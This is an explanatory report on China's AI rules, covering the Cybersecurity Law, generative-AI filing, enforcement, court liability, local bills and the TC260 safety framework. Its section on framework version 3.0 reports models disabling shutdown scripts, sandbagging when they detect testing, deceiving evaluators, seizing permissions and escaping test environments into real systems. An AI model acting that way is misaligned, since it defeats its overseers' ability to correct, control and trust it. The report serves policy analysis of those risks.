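The law does not define a large data leak, but the CAC's incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025, may serve as a guide. Under them, a leak affecting at least 1 million people counts as "relatively major", according to Inside Privacy. A company with such a leak would have four hours from discovery to make a first report, 72 hours to make a full one, and 30 days after resolving the incident to submit an analysis. Prompt reporting might reduce or eliminate its fine.

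The amendment makes less difference to this company than the twentyfold increase suggests, because the conversations contain personal information. According to Mayer Brown, the Personal Information Protection Law already allowed fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. The amended Cybersecurity Law leaves penalties for breaches of personal information rights to such laws instead of setting its own fine. Its new penalty tiers matter more when the stolen data is not personal, although the Data Security Law already allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for violations with serious consequences.

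According to Mayer Brown, the March 2025 draft provided not only for fines after a major data breach but also for closing a company's services or revoking its licences. The final version of Article 61 provides only for fines.

### A dangerous model with no leak

Now suppose the same company secures its database but trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. No one has broken into the network, no data has leaked, and the service runs normally. The company has met its duties to protect the network and respond to incidents, so it would not owe a fine under Article 61. Article 20 also would not require it to look for the capability, report it or delay the model's release.

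Two other articles come closer, and both predate the amendment. Article 24 requires a provider to act when it finds "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product, and an ambitious regulator might count a dangerous capability among the "other risks". But the law defines cybersecurity as the stable operation of networks and the protection of their data, so that reading would be hard to defend for a biological risk. Even under that reading, a provider could have such a model without breaking the rule, as long as it responded to the risk.

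Article 29 bans anyone from providing programs or tools specifically meant for activities such as breaking into networks, and from knowingly helping people who carry out such activities. It could apply to a model built for hacking. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is not specifically meant for it, so its developer would probably be liable only for continuing to help a user it knew to be an attacker.

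The law is more useful against model theft. A trained model's parameters are electronic data stored on a network, so they appear to count as network data, which operators must protect from theft. If poor security let an intruder copy them, the company could be fined, and the new tiers might apply if officials treated the theft as a large data leak or an equally severe consequence. If the company posted the parameters online for anyone to download, there would be no leak to punish, although the copies would be just as dangerous.

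## Which rules must AI providers follow while there is no AI law?

Most of AI companies' duties in China today come from six sets of rules written by ministries and agencies. Five apply to online services. The sixth, on ethics review, also covers research.

| Rules | In force since | What triggers them | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Using algorithms to select, rank or push online content | Let users switch off personalisation; no unfair price differences |
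| Provisions on deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Offering online services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video | Prevent illegal content and misuse |
| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data and control illegal output |
| Measures on labelling AI content | 1 September 2025 | Generating content for an online service, or running a platform that spreads it | Add visible and hidden labels |
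| Trial measures on AI ethics review | 2 April 2026 | AI research and other activities that may pose ethical risks | Pass an ethics review, with a second review by experts for listed activities |
| Interim measures on human-like interactive AI | 15 July 2026 | Offering the public continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Prevent dependence and remind users that they are talking to a machine |

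Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm or model with the CAC.

The law firm Latham & Watkins dates the ethics measures to 20 March 2026, while another firm, Han Kun, says they were published and took effect on 2 April. The ministries probably signed them on 20 March.

### From recommendation feeds to AI companions

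The provisions on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. Companies must explain the basic logic of their recommendations and offer a mode for minors that limits content and time, according to Han Kun's overview. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their preferences and buying habits.

"Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or alters content, such as cloned voices and virtual characters. The deep synthesis provisions are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They regulate technical suppliers as well as the companies that deal with users, and both may have to file their algorithms.

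The CAC and six other agencies issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Under the measures, providers must respect intellectual property, get consent for personal data where the law requires it, and prevent discrimination. The final text was milder than the April 2023 draft. The accounting firm PwC (2023) noted that the agencies removed the fines set by the draft itself and the power to terminate a service. Where no statute or administrative regulation sets a penalty, officials first press the provider to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. A departmental rule cannot introduce business suspension as a penalty, so the agencies presumably regard this suspension as a corrective order.

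The labelling measures require a visible label telling people that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. The visible label must stay on when a user downloads the file, IAPP explains. Platforms must warn users when they detect or suspect AI-generated content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a lawyers' review of the year, reported that more than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance had tested whether they could read one another's hidden labels.

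The measures on human-like AI address the risk that a companion chatbot can make a lonely user dependent on it, even if each message is lawful. Providers must not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted, according to 香港中通社, a Hong Kong news agency. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. The measures don't cover customer service, work assistants, education or research tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

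Xinhua listed further bans, including on encouraging suicide or self-harm, extracting state or trade secrets, and manipulating users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. Some companies reacted before the measures took effect. The companies behind several leading AI apps announced they would close their agent services on 15 July, and others moved theirs to separate apps, according to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* (2026), a compliance guide for companion AI.

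In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the measures define key concepts poorly and leave the position of some regulated companies unclear. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter when one company builds an AI companion on another's model. They also want officials to consider users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

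Chen Zihan (2026) argues in a Legal Daily commentary that China first regulated the elements of AI, such as data and networks, then the content it produced, and now the relationship between people and machines. This account fits the five rules on services well. None of the five is mainly about dangerous capabilities, which would be a fourth subject.

### Agents and minors

In late 2025 China had no binding rule specifically for AI agents, but IAPP noted that the rules on algorithms and generative AI already applied to agent services.

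The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy document on AI agents in May 2026. It calls for product standards, control of agents' behaviour and graded governance, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. It also lists 19 uses that the government wants to encourage, from manufacturing to public services.

The industry ministry's notice of 6 November is more concrete. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with a pre-installed agent, Xinhua reported. The technology site 天极网 described the main requirements:

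- The manufacturer must show in the tests for network access that the agent works properly with the device. It must also assess whether criminals could use the device for fraud.
- A company that wants to send an upgraded agent to existing devices must give the ministry a plan, stating the number and type of users, the uses and the data safeguards. Experts assess the upgrade before the company formally offers the service.
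- App stores should get developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. An agent may not force its way into an app without that consent.

The check on upgrades is unusual among Chinese AI rules because it is repeated each time the product changes. But an agent that a company runs only on its own servers would not need the check, because the requirement depends on the device.

Two days earlier, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba had published a voluntary pact on AI agents, as 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reported. They promised risk assessments, monitoring and an automatic cut-off for abnormal behaviour. The risks listed in the pact include loss of control over an agent's behaviour, actions beyond its authority and leaks of private data.

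Eight agencies issued rules on online information harmful to minors, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Companies offering algorithmic recommendations or generative AI must have systems to avoid pushing such information to minors, according to the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. The measures on human-like AI also ban content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. In September the CAC asked for comments on draft State Council provisions on minors' healthy and safe use of the internet.

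Another State Council text would raise some existing AI duties to a higher legal rank. On 3 July the CAC published a draft revision of the measures on internet information services, an administrative regulation from 2000. The broadcaster CCTV reported that the draft's section on "intelligent information services" repeats the duty to label AI content and bans people from maliciously deleting or forging labels. The draft would also let officials blacklist serious offenders and restrict or ban them from the industry. Comments closed on 2 August, and the State Council is not known to have adopted the revision.

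### Taking a chatbot to the public

A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a general chatbot in mainland China goes through roughly these steps.

The procedure depends on whose model a company uses. A company with its own model normally needs to file it. A company that only uses another company's filed model, for example through an API (a connection between programs), registers its application with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Both duties apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which probably includes any general chatbot open to the public.

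**2. The company must check its training data.** It needs lawful sources and a legal basis for using personal information, and it has to filter out illegal and harmful material.

**3. Arrange an ethics review.** The company decides whether its work may pose ethical risks and, if so, submits it to an ethics committee. Some activities then go to outside experts for a second review.

**4. Test the model.** The benchmark is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services. It is formally a recommended standard, but Mondaq's guide lists it among the current requirements that companies have to meet. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued under the same title in February 2024. TC260-003 set these pass marks:

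| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
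| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The bank of 2,000 questions covers 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of other people's rights.

These pass marks are averages, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the third test. That may be tolerable for insults or factual errors, which each do limited damage. It would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen, because a single accurate answer could be enough to make one.

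**5. File.** The company submits its assessment and other documents through the local CAC branch, and files the algorithm in a separate procedure. The 2023 measures use the term "filing" rather than "licensing", but the difference is small in practice because regulators have ordered unassessed services offline and treated unfiled ones as violations.

**6. Label and identify the service.** The company must add visible and hidden labels to the output. It must also show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's information page.

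**7. Complaints and illegal output.** The interim measures require the company to provide an accessible complaints channel and publish its procedures and response times. When the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter. If users break the law with the chatbot, the company must warn them, restrict or suspend their service, keep records and report them.

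The standards committee published a voluntary guide to emergencies in September 2025. According to Mondaq's review of 2025, the guide recommends that providers immediately report relatively serious incidents, such as a large data leak or a severe violation of core values, if they occur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or may have a bad effect on society. These criteria suit harms that spread through many users or many messages, so a case in which one person quietly got help with a weapon would probably meet neither of the numerical ones.

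A companion chatbot needs one more assessment, focused on dependence, self-harm and the protection of minors. The provider must carry it out when it launches the service or adds companion features, and again if new technology changes the service significantly. It must also do so when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or may pose a risk to national security or the public interest. The CAC can demand an assessment in other cases.

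### How many services have filed?

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had registered, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the earlier totals, from which the 2024 figures can be calculated by subtraction.

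| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have more than doubled in 2026, while filings have grown by two-thirds. In September and October, companies registered 224 applications and filed 133 services. More companies now seem to be building on existing models than releasing new ones publicly.

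The filing system now also covers generative AI that runs on the phone itself. The CAC announced three such filings in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, as 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported. A company therefore cannot avoid filing by moving a model from its own servers to its customers' phones.

The totals measure how much the system covers, but they are weak evidence of how closely officials examine each model. Only one service changed its filed details in September and October. Developers upgrade their models much more often, so many upgrades either appear as new filings or do not change the public record.

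### Enforcement in Shanghai and nationwide

In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator announced action against generative AI websites in a campaign called "Bright Sword Huangpu". Geopolitechs described it as the first published case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic AI companies under the measures on generative AI and deep synthesis.

The regulator found that some providers had not done the required security assessment, some had no safeguards against prohibited content, and some had no technical limits to prevent misuse. Officials had already ordered such services offline until they complied. Three companies put their services back online without approval or adequate security measures. The regulator summoned them, ordered them to fix all the problems and opened formal investigations.

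One of the websites had generated fake images of public figures at users' request. The other published examples concerned content, privacy or the use of people's voices. Geopolitechs' account mentions no fine, so the immediate penalty was suspension of the service until it complied. For a small website, suspension could be worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

Shanghai also directed 15 large platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping app Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning faces or voices without permission. Mondaq's review reported that by June 2025 platforms in the city had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents, and had acted against 1,400 accounts. The regulator also summoned the operator of 筑梦岛, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

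National campaigns are larger. The CAC's 2025 campaign against AI misuse first targeted unfiled models and weak controls at companies, then rumours, pornography and impersonation by users. In July 2026 the CAC announced that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a new campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC had also acted in February against false content that people spread without AI labels.

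Regulators are actively enforcing the rules, and Mondaq's review found that penalties across the country mainly concerned content management and missing filings or registrations. These violations are easy to detect from outside, since an official can search for a chatbot's filing or registration number or ask it for a forbidden image. Testing whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems requires access to the model and skilled testers. None of the published examples concerns such a capability.

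### Models that never reach the public

Article 2 of the interim measures on generative AI exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft had no such paragraph, and adding it was one of several changes that made the final measures friendlier to industry.

| How the model is used | Does the filing duty apply? |
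|---|---|
| Public chatbot in mainland China | Yes, if it could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Public application that calls a filed model | Local registration |
| Research and testing | No |
| Work by the company's own staff | No |
| Service offered only abroad | No |
| Weights posted for anyone to download | Unclear |

The exemption makes sense for the harms the measures address, and requiring universities to file for every experiment would waste time. It is much less suited to frontier risk, which can arise before release. A company could train a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and let hundreds of employees and automated agents use it for months without having to file with the CAC. The measures would apply only when the company wanted to offer the model to the public.

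Even then, the company has to show that the service is safe, which is easier than showing that the model is safe. Filters can block dangerous questions in the public version, but the model is just as capable for anyone who obtains it without the filters.

It is less clear whether the 2023 measures apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. The measures cover services provided through an API, and the filings for phones show that the model need not run on the provider's servers. The CAC could argue that posting weights for everyone in China is also a service to the public. The developer could reply that it has only published a file, and that whoever uses it to run a chatbot is the provider. Many developers never face the question because they also offer a filed chatbot of their own, though that filing would cover the chatbot and not the weights.

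The trial measures on ethics review partly fill this gap. They apply to research, so a company may need a review before it has any product. Latham & Watkins reported that the measures require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Under the August 2025 draft, the review had to consider bias, robustness and record-keeping, and a company could not go ahead with a related service until the review was complete.

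The draft listed three kinds of systems for expert review: systems that combine humans and machines, systems that can guide public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems. A powerful general model might fall under the second category because so many people would talk to it. It would then get a second review because of its influence on opinion, and the experts might not ask about weapons. An agent designed to act alone could fall under the third. The ministries can change the list, so they could add models with dangerous capabilities without a new law.

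The first review has a weakness, since a company's own committee may carry it out. The members may know the model better than any outsider, but they work for, or were chosen by, the organisation that wants to continue the project. Outside experts are more independent, but they review only the listed activities.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

Courts have begun to settle liability questions that an AI law might have answered. The Supreme People's Court's 24-article opinion of 7 September 2026 is its first document devoted to AI disputes. Mondaq published most of the text. The opinion draws on the Civil Code and the laws on copyright, consumer protection and personal information. It cannot create a licensing requirement or a duty to test.

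Unless a statute says otherwise, a victim has to show that the developer, provider or user of an AI system was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, how large its risks were, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and whether they could technically have done more. They should also take account of the differences between open and closed models, and between general and specialised ones. Both sets of scholars' drafts would help victims more by making some companies prove that they were not at fault.

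The opinion's main provisions for AI companies are these:

| Subject | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | If a chatbot's output violates someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim gives notice with initial evidence |
| Malicious prompts | A user who tricks a chatbot into producing such content is liable, and the provider may be too if it ignores a notice |
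| Cloned faces and voices | Using a recognisable likeness or voice without consent is generally unlawful |
| Training on public personal data | Generally lawful within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused or the effect on them is significant |
| Products | Makers and sellers of physical AI products are liable for defects |
| Evidence | If a party withholds records without good reason, judges may accept the other side's account of them |

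The provision on products appears to leave out models that exist only as software, so someone harmed through a downloaded model would normally have to prove fault. Fault matters less in product liability, which someone injured by a defective robot can rely on. For open-source software, the court allows an exemption when a developer supplies part of the code free of charge and discloses its functions and safety risks. The court does not specify whether a complete set of model weights can count as part of the code.

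The opinion gives developers a financial reason to test for dangerous capabilities, since a company that knew of a serious risk and did nothing would struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions. But a company that never tested might argue that it could not have known of the risk, and the judge would have to decide whether it should have known. Lawsuits also work poorly for very large harms, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns and victims would be paid only after the disaster, if at all.

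Judges can act earlier only if someone shows that a provider is violating, or is about to violate, their personality rights and that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. They may then order the provider to stop the service. This helps a deepfake victim who knows what is happening, but not the future victims of a dangerous model, who do not know they will be harmed and would have no evidence to bring.

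### Local AI bills and the draft data rules

Provinces and cities are also drafting their own AI regulations. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first in 2022, before large language models were widely known, and those regulations focused on developing the industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state-run magazine Outlook Weekly, describes the progress of the new bills as of mid-October.

| Place | Stage | Notable provisions |
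|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Third reading expected soon | Promotion of AI development |
| Jiangsu province | In first reading | Providers must explain important algorithmic decisions on request |
| Nanjing | In first reading | Limited trials of new technology; monitoring of jobs |
| Suzhou | In first reading | Uses in robotics, self-driving vehicles and drones |
| Wuxi | In first reading | Safety duties for generative AI providers |
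| Xiamen | In first reading | AI advisers who work on site with companies |
| Hangzhou | First reading expected soon | Limited trials; open-source AI; action against layoffs that use AI as a pretext |
| Guangdong province | First reading expected soon | Rules for trade in tokens, the units by which AI services measure use |

All the bills still mainly promote industry, but their safety rules are firmer than those in the two regulations of 2022. They gather national requirements on security assessment, ethics review, filing and labelling into one text. Jiangsu's duty to explain covers decisions in public administration, health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou would require algorithm providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and to tell users about the algorithms' limits.

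The bills keep the graded supervision that Shenzhen and Shanghai introduced. High-risk applications need an advance assessment and a risk-warning system. For medium- and low-risk applications, companies disclose information in advance and officials step in afterwards if necessary. Where the risks of a new technology are uncertain, Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow regulatory sandboxes of limited scope.

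The new bills base the grade mainly on how people use AI. The same model could be high-risk when it helps doctors make decisions but low-risk in a game. This is sensible for most harms, but it gives officials no obvious way to grade a powerful general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told the magazine that the grade would also depend on the system's level of intelligence and a risk assessment. If the city's detailed standards follow that description, they could take capability into account.

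Hangzhou's choices matter beyond the city because DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters there, but its bill mainly encourages open source, by rewarding open projects and supporting international exchange. A city that wants to keep such companies has little reason to be the first to impose a costly test on their models, especially if other cities do not.

Under the National Data Administration's 12-measure draft policy of late November, AI companies should take reasonable steps to prevent output that endangers national security or the public interest, violates privacy or copyright, or goes against mainstream values. They should also have emergency procedures and a channel for complaints, 經濟通 reported.

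A company that has followed the law and taken such steps could cite this to reduce or avoid liability. The proposal fits the Supreme People's Court's approach, in which judges consider precautions when deciding fault. How much it would improve safety depends on which steps count as reasonable. If a good content filter is enough, companies will invest in filters, but if officials or judges also expected tests for dangerous capabilities, companies would have a reason to run those tests too.

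The people Outlook Weekly interviewed did not expect local rules to replace national ones. They wanted national law to state that AI has no legal personality and to divide responsibility among its providers, deployers and users. They also wanted it to settle questions about intellectual property in training data, citizens' rights and supervision across regions. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, saw the similar provisions in the bills as an emerging consensus that national lawmakers could use.

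## What do China's safety frameworks and standards say about frontier risk?

Chinese officials have addressed catastrophic AI risk most openly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose latest edition covers models that deceive their testers, escape test environments and improve themselves. Standards bodies are also writing firmer requirements, starting with AI agents.

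### Three editions of the framework

The framework comes from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), China's main body for AI safety standards, which works under the CAC's guidance. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee released the first edition in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Geopolitechs described the first edition as a governance "toolbox", not hard law, and thought it was mainly useful as preparation for more detailed rules.

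The framework covered the risk of losing control of AI from the start. In 2024, TC260 wrote that no one could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The committee also warned that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

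Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility that an AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to seek power. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. TC260 also now listed loss of control over information about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a separate risk, because models learn the underlying science from their training data.

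TC260 also acknowledged in version 2.0 that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The Carnegie Endowment considered this a significant step but found the remedy unsatisfying. TC260 proposed only better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

### Deception, escape and self-improvement in version 3.0

The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. It moves from hypothetical dangers to reported behaviour, and describes models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions.

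The drafters support this with examples from industry reports. When told to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. Others recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. To improve their scores, some exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and enter real systems. The last case closely resembles the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026.

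TC260 goes further in the preface than in the examples, saying it sees signs that AI is already speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升). It wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. It also calls for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but doesn't set out any in the preface.

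TC260 now says the central difficulty with open models is that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no one can update or repair every copy. The committee also criticises closed models, because one company designs their safeguards and outsiders find them hard to audit, and it does not favour either kind of release.

The framework covers many concerns besides frontier risk. TC260 counts foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, also finds threats to ideological security, loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions in the text. The drafters want AI to remain under human control at all times, but they call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

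### How does the framework grade risk?

TC260 introduced principles for grading risk in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 3.0, the grade depends on how intelligent the AI is, and where and how widely people use it. OhmyNews reported that there are five levels and that the measures should match the level.

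The second criterion, level of intelligence, matters most for frontier risk because it would let officials treat a very capable model as dangerous however it is used. An unreleased model could still score low on the other two criteria, and would then reach a top grade only if a high level of intelligence is enough by itself.

### What does version 3.0 ask of developers?

The framework has separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, pointed out in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training. Most Chinese AI rules apply later. But the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow the training. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators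 inside AI companies, with continuing access to their training systems.

Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft version 3.0, described a different arrangement to the state broadcaster CCTV, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. The tests would change as the technology did. The arrangement could work well if the third parties had enough access and skill, but the testing is not yet in place. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in the same report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China still lacked regular professional tests of safety guardrails, polluted training data and back doors in open-source components.

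An annex on agents is more practical. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. These precautions are sensible against mistakes and hijacking, but less reliable against the models in TC260's own examples, which got around the limits on them.

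### From guidance to binding standard

Law lecturer Wen Yuheng said in a CCTV interview that companies might follow a voluntary framework because regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them, and customers may trust companies that comply. A judge weighing a developer's precautions under the Supreme People's Court's opinion could use it similarly.

The more usual route is through a national standard, whose prefix shows its legal force. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. A recommended standard can become binding in practice when officials rely on it to make a decision. This happened to the standard for generative AI services through the filing process. A company can in principle ignore the standard, but it then has to convince the CAC in some other way that its service is safe.

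Officials can also make a standard mandatory later. In June 2026 they published seven guidance standards on how AI agents identify themselves, find one another, communicate and use tools. The market regulator plans to make the parts on identity codes mandatory at a suitable time, 經濟通 reported. Identity codes would help investigators find out whose agent caused harm, but they wouldn't limit what an agent can do.

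Officials are going straight to a mandatory standard for the basic safety of agents, without issuing a voluntary one first. In July 2026 the national standards authority approved work on *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). The CAC is responsible for the standard, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. The standard will cover leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from the user's intentions, according to an industry newspaper report republished by Xinhua. The drafters want requirements that inspectors can test and that regulators can use to control access to the market.

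This is the most promising of the current projects because it would be mandatory and would cover what AI does as well as what it writes. But the standard is for agents offered to the public, so a developer whose agents write code and run experiments inside its own laboratory would probably not have to meet it, even though an agent could escape from there.

### Which standards bear on frontier risk?

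The main published and planned documents, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Document | Force | Status | Connection with frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Published September 2026 | Loss of control, deception, cyberattacks, open models |
| Guide to AI emergencies | Voluntary | Published September 2025 | Brief reference only |
| Agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026 | Guidance | Published June 2026; identity codes may become mandatory | Tracing agents |
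| Guide to the security of agent interaction | Voluntary | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | Agents' use of tools and contact with other agents |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory | Drafting approved July 2026 | Permissions, tools, departure from instructions |
| Data processing by agents | Not yet settled | Proposed in spring 2026 | Approval by two people for some high-impact operations |
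| Agent testing, classification and collaboration | Not yet settled | Proposed in a 2026 TC260 report | Possible tests of autonomous behaviour |

The two-person check appears in SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) and would apply to uses such as critical infrastructure. The last row comes from a TC260 report on threats from agents. The report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. It concentrates on operational problems such as data leaks and cascading failures, but also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

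Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the standards in the table is mainly about a model's ability to help with a biological or chemical weapon. The standards prioritize agents, which fits the products Chinese companies are now selling. It is also easier to test whether a public agent might empty someone's bank account than whether a model might assist a terrorist.

More standards may follow. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, a subject that had previously shared a group with others such as quantum computing. The chairman, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, AI Safety in China reported. The vice-chairs come from bodies including the computer emergency centre and a police research institute. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350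 participants, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Not all the institutions involved share Zhou's priorities. According to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" in a November 2025 report. The incidents of 2026 may have changed that view. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems.

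### The NDRC's promise of life-cycle standards and disclosure

At the NDRC's press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical norms "covering AI's entire life cycle" (覆盖人工智能全生命周期), according to Caixin. If the NDRC means this literally, the standards would apply during development as well as after launch. They could then cover research and internal use, which the generative AI measures exempt. Wang is not reported to have said whether the standards would be mandatory, who would write them or when.

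Foreign summaries report that Wang called for companies to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but Caixin's short report does not mention this. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, in Vietnamese, and SBS, in Korean, both use words for "disclose" that normally mean making something public. Neither says who would receive the disclosures, when they would be due or which incidents would count.

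How useful disclosure is will depend on those details. If companies had to report a dangerous capability when they found it, before release, officials would have time to respond. If companies had to report only after an incident, officials might not learn of the capability until someone had used it. Publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it can also help attackers, so a workable rule would probably require a confidential report first and a public one later.

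Open-weight models make this harder because no one can repair every copy after a flaw becomes public. Wang nevertheless said China would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, Báo Mới reported. The government also plans to regularly review how its AI rules work and revise outdated ones. Wang called for countries to share information on vulnerabilities and respond to risks together, saying no company, industry or country could make AI safe alone.

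### What have Chinese developers promised?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance whose secretariat is at CAICT. The commitments include setting up safety teams, testing models by attacking them as a hostile user would, and being open about what the models can and cannot do.

CAICT led the release of an expanded version in Shanghai in July 2025, which added commitments to cooperate internationally and prevent frontier risks. According to IT Home, CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the additions as minor and noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. It also reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the separate commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies from several countries promised to publish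 plans for managing severe risks. Compliance among signatories from other countries was also uneven.

CAICT also runs safety assessments and invited companies to register for the first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to register.

### The red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

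The most detailed Chinese proposal on frontier risk came from a laboratory and a safety organisation. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two thresholds for each major risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks a risk that society should not accept. Together they create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
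|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

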